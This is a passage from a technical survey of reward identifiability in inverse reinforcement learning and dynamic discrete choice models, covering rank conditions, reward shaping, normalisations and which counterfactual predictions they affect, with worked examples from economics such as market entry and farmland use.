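Two nearly identical agents may satisfy the rank condition and still be of little use. Suppose the analyst estimates the first agent's probability of staying in x as 0.802 instead of 0.8. The least-squares estimate of c₁(x) − c₁(y) then rises from 1 to 1.01 if γ₂ = 0, but from 1 to 1.44 if γ₂ = 0.49. An error of 0.002 is typical after 40,000 visits to x.

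Cao and colleagues suggest checking the ratio of the system's largest singular value to its second-smallest, since a large ratio means that small errors in the policies can cause large errors in the reward. When the transitions are estimated, a tiny error can also make a matrix that fails the rank test appear to pass. Rolland and colleagues give a safer test for when every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the truth: the second-smallest singular value must exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. With five actions, ε = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is 0.14.

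*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the rank condition holds but the recovered reward is the negative of the true one. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, with γ = 0.9. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in state 0 changes the probability of the next state by β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but when β is tiny, the agents in both environments act almost randomly, and the negative of the true reward explains their behaviour nearly as well as the true reward does.

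Now put an agent in a third environment, where it can stay in state 0 or move to state 1 for good. With the true reward, it leaves state 0 with probability 0.79 at each step. With the reversed reward, it leaves with probability 0.04, and its average loss over the two starting states is 4.81. (The paper prints a different transition law for this environment, but its reported numbers match this one.)

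Their remedy is to measure the angles between the two environments' sets of shaping terms. The smallest angle is always zero because both sets contain the constants, so they use the second-smallest, θ. If both agents are nearly optimal under the recovered reward, the loss in any new environment is at most proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2). Halving a small θ roughly quadruples this bound. In a grid where one agent faced a north wind and the other an east wind, stronger winds increased θ, and the recovered reward transferred better.

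The bound is too loose for estimating how much data an analyst needs. With γ = 0.9, τ = 1 and rewards of up to 1, one of its factors is exp(20), or about 500 million.

#### Choosing which environments to observe

An analyst who can change the environment can look for environments whose differences reveal more about the reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first cycle through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. They then repeatedly pick the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After the first phase, the bound on the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In an environment outside the set, parts of the reward that none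 of the available environments reveals can cause a further loss, which more demonstrations don't reduce.

In a test with 100 random mazes, actively choosing each maze from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The active method often chose mazes whose goals were unreachable. If an agent wanders at random in such a maze, its behaviour shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding. The guarantee requires the initial cycling phase, but the version without it did better in the mazes. All the experiments used small, finite environments.

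An analyst who cares about only one new environment can estimate the reward in the old environment and then plan with it in the new one, but errors in the estimate carry over. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead solve the Bellman equations of both environments together, which removes the first-order effect of errors in the old environment's equation. Tests in a sepsis simulator supported their theory.

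### Rewards that ignore the action

With only one agent, an analyst can restrict the reward instead. If it depends only on the state, it cancels when we compare two actions:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ ( E[c(s′) | s,a] − E[c(s′) | s,b] )

This gives |S|(|A| − 1) equations for the |S| values of c. Cao and colleagues show that a solution determines the reward up to a constant exactly when only constant functions have the same expected next value under every action in each state. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is also the condition for identifying an unrestricted reward from two discount factors in one environment.

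Fu, Luo and Levine gave an earlier condition for AIRL, their adversarial method. The condition links two states if the agent could reach either from the same state in one step, and requires chains of such links to connect all states. Cao and colleagues found that it left the role of actions imprecise. If an agent has only one action, random transitions can link every pair of states, but the agent's behaviour reveals nothing about its reward. They prove that this linking condition is the right one if transitions are deterministic, or if each state offers as many actions with linearly independent effects as it has possible next states.

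The condition fails for a driver who alternates between day and night shifts regardless of his actions. Adding k to every reward on day shifts and subtracting k/γ from every reward on night shifts changes none of his decisions.

Behaviour can contradict the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. If the equations have no solution, as in the two-state example, no state-only reward fits. But a solution doesn't confirm the assumption, because the log-policy, used as a reward that depends on the action, fits any behaviour. This check is also weak when there are few actions. If the reward is identified, two actions provide only one restriction, however many states there are.

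With continuous actions, the result of the test depends on the reference measure. If the reference measure is ordinary length, a quadratic reward that ignores the action could fit only a driver who removes the whole deviation at each step. With the normal reference measure used earlier, such a reward fits the lane driver, who removes only half.

### Rewards that stay the same until a known end

An agent that acts for a fixed number of steps changes its behaviour as the end approaches, even if its reward never changes. Its policies at different times can therefore be used in place of policies from several agents.

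Suppose an agent in the two-state example has the same reward as before, γ = 0.5, and receives no reward after the last step. On that step it stays in x with probability 0.708, just like the agent who ignores the future. One step earlier, the probability is 0.787. The log-odds of staying differ by 0.42 between the two steps. Dividing by γ shows that being in x on the last step is worth 0.84 more than being in y. This difference and the last-step policy together determine the reward up to a constant.

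In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study when this works for deterministic transitions. If every state-action pair can eventually lead to every other, a long enough horizon identifies the reward if and only if the lengths of all possible cycles have no common factor greater than one. The driver with alternating shifts fails this condition because all his cycles have even length. One state in which the agent can remain is enough to meet it, so Kim and colleagues advise a neuroscientist studying mice in a maze to let the mouse stand still. An analyst who knows the transitions can check the condition in time proportional to the number of possible transitions. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions, provided that different action sequences lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits.

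The analyst must also know what each final state is worth. For any function k(s), adding k to the terminal reward and k − γPk to the reward at every earlier step leaves all policies unchanged. Setting the terminal reward to zero rules out such changes, but it is an assumption about every state, like a normalisation. This assumption may be reasonable for a game that really ends, but a worker on a fixed-term contract probably cares what state they are in when the contract ends.

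An analyst can use the policies to check whether any reward that is constant over time fits, but not whether the terminal assumption is right. If the agent doesn't expect an end, its policy stays the same throughout. An analyst who assumes that nothing follows the last record would then recover log π plus a constant as the reward, as if the agent ignored the future.

### A few features or a few changes

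Known features reduce the number of unknowns. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons beyond its control. With 400 states and two firms facing different amounts of variation, the rank was 552, short of the 799 needed to identify an unrestricted reward. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the data identified all three weights exactly, with no free constant.

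Observed choices can test a formula for the rewards only if it has fewer free parameters than the policy has independent choice probabilities. Rust's 90 conditions on the costs leave 90 free parameters, one for each of the policy's 90 probabilities, so they fit any policy. The straight-line cost curve leaves only two free parameters, so it places 88 testable restrictions on the policy.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward change over time, which leaves one free number per state at every step. They look for the compatible reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, repeatedly finding the longest stretch that a single reward can explain. They prove that it runs in polynomial time and gives the smallest possible number of changes.

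The method can only give a minimum number of times the reward changed, such as three. More than one reward may fit the behaviour with that minimum number of changes. For example, if one of the periods in which the reward stays the same lasts a single step, any shaping function fits that step.

Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards built from a few unknown features whose weights vary over time. Finding the smallest number of features means minimising the rank of a matrix, which is hard, so they solve a convex approximation instead. Here too, the data can show that a given number of features is too small, but an agent's actual reward may be more complicated than the simplest one that fits.

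## Which conclusions depend on the normalisation and on the choice model?

An analyst who cannot justify any particular normalisation can still determine exactly which of two policies is better, and by how much, as long as the discount factor and the transition law stay the same. Under those conditions, every compatible reward gives the same difference in value between the two policies.

### Log π is enough to rank policies

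Let ρ be any policy, whether or not anyone has ever followed it. For somebody who follows ρ from state s, the shaping terms in a compatible reward r = log π + c − γPc cancel over time, except for c at the start:

value of ρ under r = value of ρ under log π + c(s)

The last term is the same for every policy, so it cancels when we subtract one policy's value from another's. An entropy bonus wouldn't change this, because the bonus depends on the policy and not on the reward.

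In the two-state example, starting from x, always staying gives a total reward of −0.446 and always moving gives −2.608 when log π is the reward. With "move" as a zero-reward anchor, the totals are 2.162 and 0. The difference is 2.162 in both cases.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* therefore treats exact reward recovery as unnecessary for comparing policies. To find out which of two treatment protocols its doctors would prefer, a hospital can score both with the logarithms of the doctors' choice probabilities. It doesn't need to know the temperature τ, because τ multiplies every difference between scores by the same positive number.

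van der Laan and colleagues extend the result to an agent who adapts to a new situation. If an analyst removes some actions or changes the temperature, every compatible reward still predicts the same new policy. Shaping adds c(s) to the Q-value of each remaining action in a state, so it can't change how they compare. If the temperature in the two-state example falls from 1 to 0.5, the probability of staying rises from 0.8 to 0.95 in x and falls from 0.5 to 0.45 in y, whichever compatible reward the analyst uses. (Lowering the temperature costs the agent more entropy bonus in y, where its choices are more random, so x becomes relatively more attractive.)

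### An agent who stops planning ahead

The agreement no longer holds when the discount factor changes. Suppose the agent in the two-state example keeps its reward but γ falls from 0.5 to 0, so the agent chooses by immediate reward alone.

| Normalisation | c(x) − c(y) | Predicted probability of staying in x | Predicted probability of staying in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| "move" earns 0 | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.576 |
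| average 0, equal weights | 0.223 | 0.782 | 0.528 |
| average 0, weights π | −0.227 | 0.818 | 0.472 |
| "stay" earns 0 | −0.940 | 0.865 | 0.385 |

All four rewards fit the original behaviour perfectly, but they give different predictions about whether the agent will usually stay in y. The predicted log-odds of staying there are 0.5 × (c(x) − c(y)). The original behaviour is compatible with any c, so for every probability between zero and one, there is a compatible reward that predicts it. The behaviour still restricts the predictions for x and y jointly, because their log-odds must add up to log 4.

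To see what goes wrong in general, let γ′ and P′ be the new discount factor and transition law, and split the old shaping term:

c − γPc = (c − γ′P′c) + (γ′P′c − γPc)

The first bracket is a shaping term in the new environment, so it has no effect on behaviour there. The second is a real change in the reward and usually alters the agent's choices, unless c is constant or this term is also a shaping term in the new environment.

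### Firms that enter and leave a market

Economists call such predictions counterfactuals and have studied which ones remain correct under a wrong normalisation. *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013) considers a firm that decides each period whether to operate. The firm pays an entry cost when it starts and a fixed cost while it runs, and it receives a scrap value when it closes. Entry and exit decisions don't identify these three amounts separately, so most applied studies set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero.

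A simulation in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows the consequences. It uses a discount factor of 0.95. The last three rows are for a firm that is outside the market when demand is low.

| | Truth | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
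| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Probability of entry now | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| With an entry subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| With a 10% cut in entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

Both normalisations are forms of reward shaping. Setting the scrap value to zero lowers the value of already being in the market by 10. A firm that enters reaches that position one period later, so its entry cost must fall by 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 to keep entry equally likely. This makes the estimated entry cost negative, meaning that firms appear to be paid to enter.

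A subsidy of 0.9 adds the same known amount under every normalisation, so the predictions agree. But a 10 percent cut in the entry cost is worth 0.9 when that cost is 9, and 11.35 when it is 113.5. When the estimated cost is −0.5, the cut acts as a small tax, and the model predicts less entry. The estimated effect on the firm's value varies even more. The true effect is 5.5, but the estimate is −0.3 with a zero scrap value and 89.8 with a zero fixed cost.

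Aguirregabiria and Suzuki simulate a change in the transition law instead. The firms in their model need land, as hotels do, and all three costs depend on its price. They lower the average land price from 10 to 9, so at any given current price, firms expect lower prices later than they did before. A potential entrant has more reason to wait, and an existing firm has more reason to sell before its land loses value. The true probabilities of entering and staying therefore fall at every price.

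With the scrap value set to zero, the model predicts that both rise. At a price of 10, it predicts that entry rises from 5.3 to 7.3 percent. The model attributes the effect of land prices on exit entirely to the fixed cost, so the prospect of cheaper land makes staying more attractive in the model. Averaged over all land prices, entry does increase, because low prices become more common, but the model overstates the increase. The true average rises from 7.1 to 10.4 percent, while the model predicts 15.1 percent.

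### Which changes are safe?

Norets and Tang (2014) also showed that known additions to the rewards have a unique predicted effect, but a change in the transition law generally does not. For almost any change to the model, Kalouptsidi and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for the predicted effect to be unique.

| Change | Do all compatible rewards predict the same behaviour? |
|---|---|
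| Adding known amounts to rewards | yes |
| Multiplying all rewards by one positive number | yes |
| Removing an action, with other transitions unchanged | yes |
| Adding an action | if its reward and transitions combine those of existing actions in suitable proportions, apart from a known amount |
| Changing some rewards by a percentage | not in general |
| Changing the discount factor or transition law | not in general |

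Buying a replacement engine from a second supplier is an example of a safe new action. If the engines are identical and the price difference is known, the new action has the same transitions as the existing replacement action, and its reward differs by a known amount.

For the last row, choose any action J as the reference and define, for each other action a,

A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹

If the reward for the reference action J rises by w(s), the reward for each action a must rise by A_a w to leave behaviour unchanged. Predictions under different normalisations agree exactly when every A_a is the same before and after the change. In the two-state example with "move" as the reference, raising its reward by 1 in x requires raising the reward for staying by 0.667 in x and 0.333 in y. If γ changes to 0, the required increases become 1 in x and 0 in y, so the predictions disagree.

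We can sometimes predict how a change in rewards will affect behaviour but not how it will affect welfare. For example, doubling all rewards has the same effect on choices under every reward compatible with the observed behaviour. But it also doubles c, so the change in the agent's value includes c(s), which behaviour doesn't determine.

Rust used his bus model to predict how often Zurcher would replace engines at different replacement costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the predicted effect of a percentage increase in this cost is not unique if the cost may vary with mileage. Rust gets a unique answer because he assumes the cost is the same at every mileage. For a fixed increase of $1,000, an analyst would not need that assumption, only the dollar value of one unit of reward.

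#### An example from American farmland

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also test a normalisation on real data. Each year, the owner of a field decides whether to plant crops. An earlier model by Scott used the normalisation that leaving a field without crops involves no switching cost, however long ago the last crop was. To test this assumption, Kalouptsidi and colleagues add the resale prices of farmland, which they treat as a measure of the value function c(s), because no normalisation is needed if c is known.

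The resale data reject Scott's assumption. Taking a field out of crops the year after a harvest costs an estimated $2,380 per acre, with a 95 percent interval from $1,900 to $4,050. This check itself assumes that the price of a field equals its value to the owner.

The two versions of the model predict exactly the same amount of planted land if crop returns rise permanently. Returns enter the reward through a measured variable whose coefficient the data identify, so the rise adds a known amount to the reward. But the two versions predict responses in opposite directions to an increase in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause. That increase evidently depends on the estimated switching costs, because the two versions would have given the same prediction for an increase of a known dollar amount per acre.

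### Is a normalisation harmless?

Aguirregabiria and Suzuki observe that most applied papers call a zero scrap value or fixed cost a normalisation rather than an assumption, without working out how it affects their results. The term "normalisation" suggests a choice of units. The agent's behaviour cannot contradict the choice of zero, and in every case marked "yes" in the table, that choice makes no difference to predicted behaviour.

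Where the normalisation makes no difference, log π gives the same answer, so the analyst does not need to normalise. The normalisation affects the conclusion when the analyst needs a particular reward to interpret the agent's motives or to predict behaviour under a new transition law. It is then a substantive assumption and needs the same kind of support as any other claim about the agent's preferences.

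One practical check is to repeat the calculation under several plausible normalisations. If the results differ as much as they do for the entry subsidy, the data don't determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because an untried normalisation might give a different result.

### One agent's behaviour can't refute the softmax model

The results so far assume that the agent follows the softmax model. Cao and colleagues proved that every policy that gives all actions positive probability is compatible with some reward under this model, so a good fit can't confirm the assumption. Restrictions on the reward can make the model testable, but a failed test doesn't show whether the restriction or the softmax rule is wrong.

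People depart from the model in known ways. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people discount hyperbolically, so a delay of one day matters more today than it would a year from now. People are also often sensitive to risk, while the standard models assume an agent who cares only about the average outcome.

Skalse and Abate ask how large such departures can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for avoiding faulty conclusions when agents deviate from each of three models, in which agents always take the best action, maximise reward plus causal entropy, or are Boltzmann-rational (a related form of noisy choice). The conditions concern the model of behaviour, so they apply to every algorithm that uses that model.

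Whether a deviation matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. A wrong temperature changes the size of the inferred rewards but not the ranking of policies. In a one-off choice, the analyst can also rank the actions correctly as long as the agent takes better actions more often.

A small deviation can still cause a large error in the size of a reward. At Rust's estimates, the odds that Zurcher keeps a new engine are about 17,000 to 1, which implies a replacement cost of 9.76. If a clerk wrongly records a replacement once in every 1,000 months, the observed odds fall to about 940 to 1. An analyst who calculates the cost from these odds gets 6.85, which is 30 percent too low.

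More accurate models of behaviour should help. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) found large errors in rewards inferred with wrong models, and smaller errors when the models were closer to the truth. Learning the model of behaviour from the same data as the reward is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a method which prefers simple explanations can always find degenerate ones, in which the reward and the model of behaviour together fit the data but are both wrong.

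### Other shock distributions

In the economic account, the softmax rule comes from independent Gumbel shocks. Other distributions lead to a very similar theory. Let ℓ(s,a) = V(s) − Q(s,a), as for the agent who always takes the best action. Kalouptsidi and colleagues use the fact that, for any known shock distribution with full support, the choice probabilities determine ℓ. The compatible rewards are then

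r(s,a) = −ℓ(s,a) + c(s) − γ E[c(s′) | s,a]

ℓ is −log π when the shocks are Gumbel with mean zero and τ = 1. A different shock distribution changes ℓ, but c can still be chosen freely, so the analyst still needs a normalisation and the same counterfactuals depend on it.

The choice of shock distribution matters most for rare actions. With two actions and normal shocks of the same variance as the Gumbel shocks, the difference between the Q-values is 1.81 times the normal quantile of the choice probability. For an action with probability 0.2, the gap is 1.53, compared with 1.39 under the softmax model. For Zurcher's replacement of a new engine, the gap is 7.0 instead of 9.76.

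Such changes can reverse the ranking of policies, which a normalisation can't do. Suppose a shopper makes three unrelated purchases in quick succession, so discounting hardly matters. In each, the shopper nearly always buys a usual product but occasionally buys an alternative. The shopper chooses the alternative once in 1,000 times in the first purchase, and 35 times in 1,000 in each of the second and third. One policy takes the alternative only in the first purchase, and another takes it only in the second and third.

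| Shocks | Loss from one very rare choice | Loss from two less rare choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 6.91 | 6.63 |
| normal | 5.61 | 6.57 |

Making two less rare choices is better than making a single very rare one if the shocks are Gumbel, but worse if they are normal. So log π is enough to rank policies only in the softmax model. Norets and Tang don't assume that the analyst knows the shock distribution, and they get a range of possible answers instead of one.

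### Similar actions in a large action set

Assuming that the shocks are independent is separate from assuming a shape for their distribution, and independence becomes harder to believe as the action set grows. A shop with 1,000 products sells many close substitutes. A shopper who wants yoghurt today values every brand of yoghurt more, so the shocks to those products rise together. The extreme case is one action split into duplicates, such as the ten mechanics who can replace an engine.

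The assumed choice model matters even for a counterfactual that does not depend on the normalisation. Suppose a shopper buys yoghurt A on 2 percent of visits and yoghurt B on another 2 percent, and the shop stops selling A. In a one-off choice, the softmax model divides A's share among the remaining products in proportion to their own shares, so B's share rises only to 2.04 percent. If the shopper instead buys B whenever they would have bought A, B's share rises to 4 percent.

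Economists often use a nested logit model, which lets products in the same group share part of their shock. If the model's parameter for the yoghurt group is 0.5, where 1 means independence, B rises to 2.9 percent. But the analyst has to choose the groups, and can't check that choice using records from an unchanging shop. A completely general model needs no groups, but with 1,000 products it has 499,500 pairwise correlations.

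We can test the choice model on days when A is out of stock. Every compatible reward predicts the same behaviour after an action disappears, so changing c can't explain a failed prediction. If B's share jumps to 4 percent on those days, while the shopper's preferences and the consequences of each purchase stay the same, the softmax model with independent shocks is wrong.

### Choosing a reward for a purpose

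When the data are compatible with several rewards, the analyst can choose the reward that risks the smallest error in a particular use. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops this idea and argues that the best choice depends on the application and need not be one of the compatible rewards.

The two-state example shows how an incompatible reward can be the safest choice. Suppose the analyst knows only that moving uses fuel and never earns more than staying, and wants to predict what the agent will do when γ = 0. The probability of staying is then at least 0.5 in each state, and at most 0.8 because the two log-odds add up to log 4.

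A prediction of 0.65 in both states can't be wrong by more than 0.15. No compatible reward makes this prediction, because the two log-odds add up to 1.24 instead of the required 1.39. The best compatible reward predicts two thirds in both states and could be wrong by 0.167. A reward that doesn't fit the original behaviour can therefore give a slightly smaller maximum error across the two states.

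If only y matters, the analyst can do equally well with a compatible reward. One such reward predicts 0.65 in y and 0.683 in x, so the error could reach 0.15 in y and 0.183 in x. If only x matters, a different compatible reward is best. Without the assumption about fuel, any probability between zero and one would be possible in each state, so the safest prediction would be 0.5, which could be wrong by almost 0.5.
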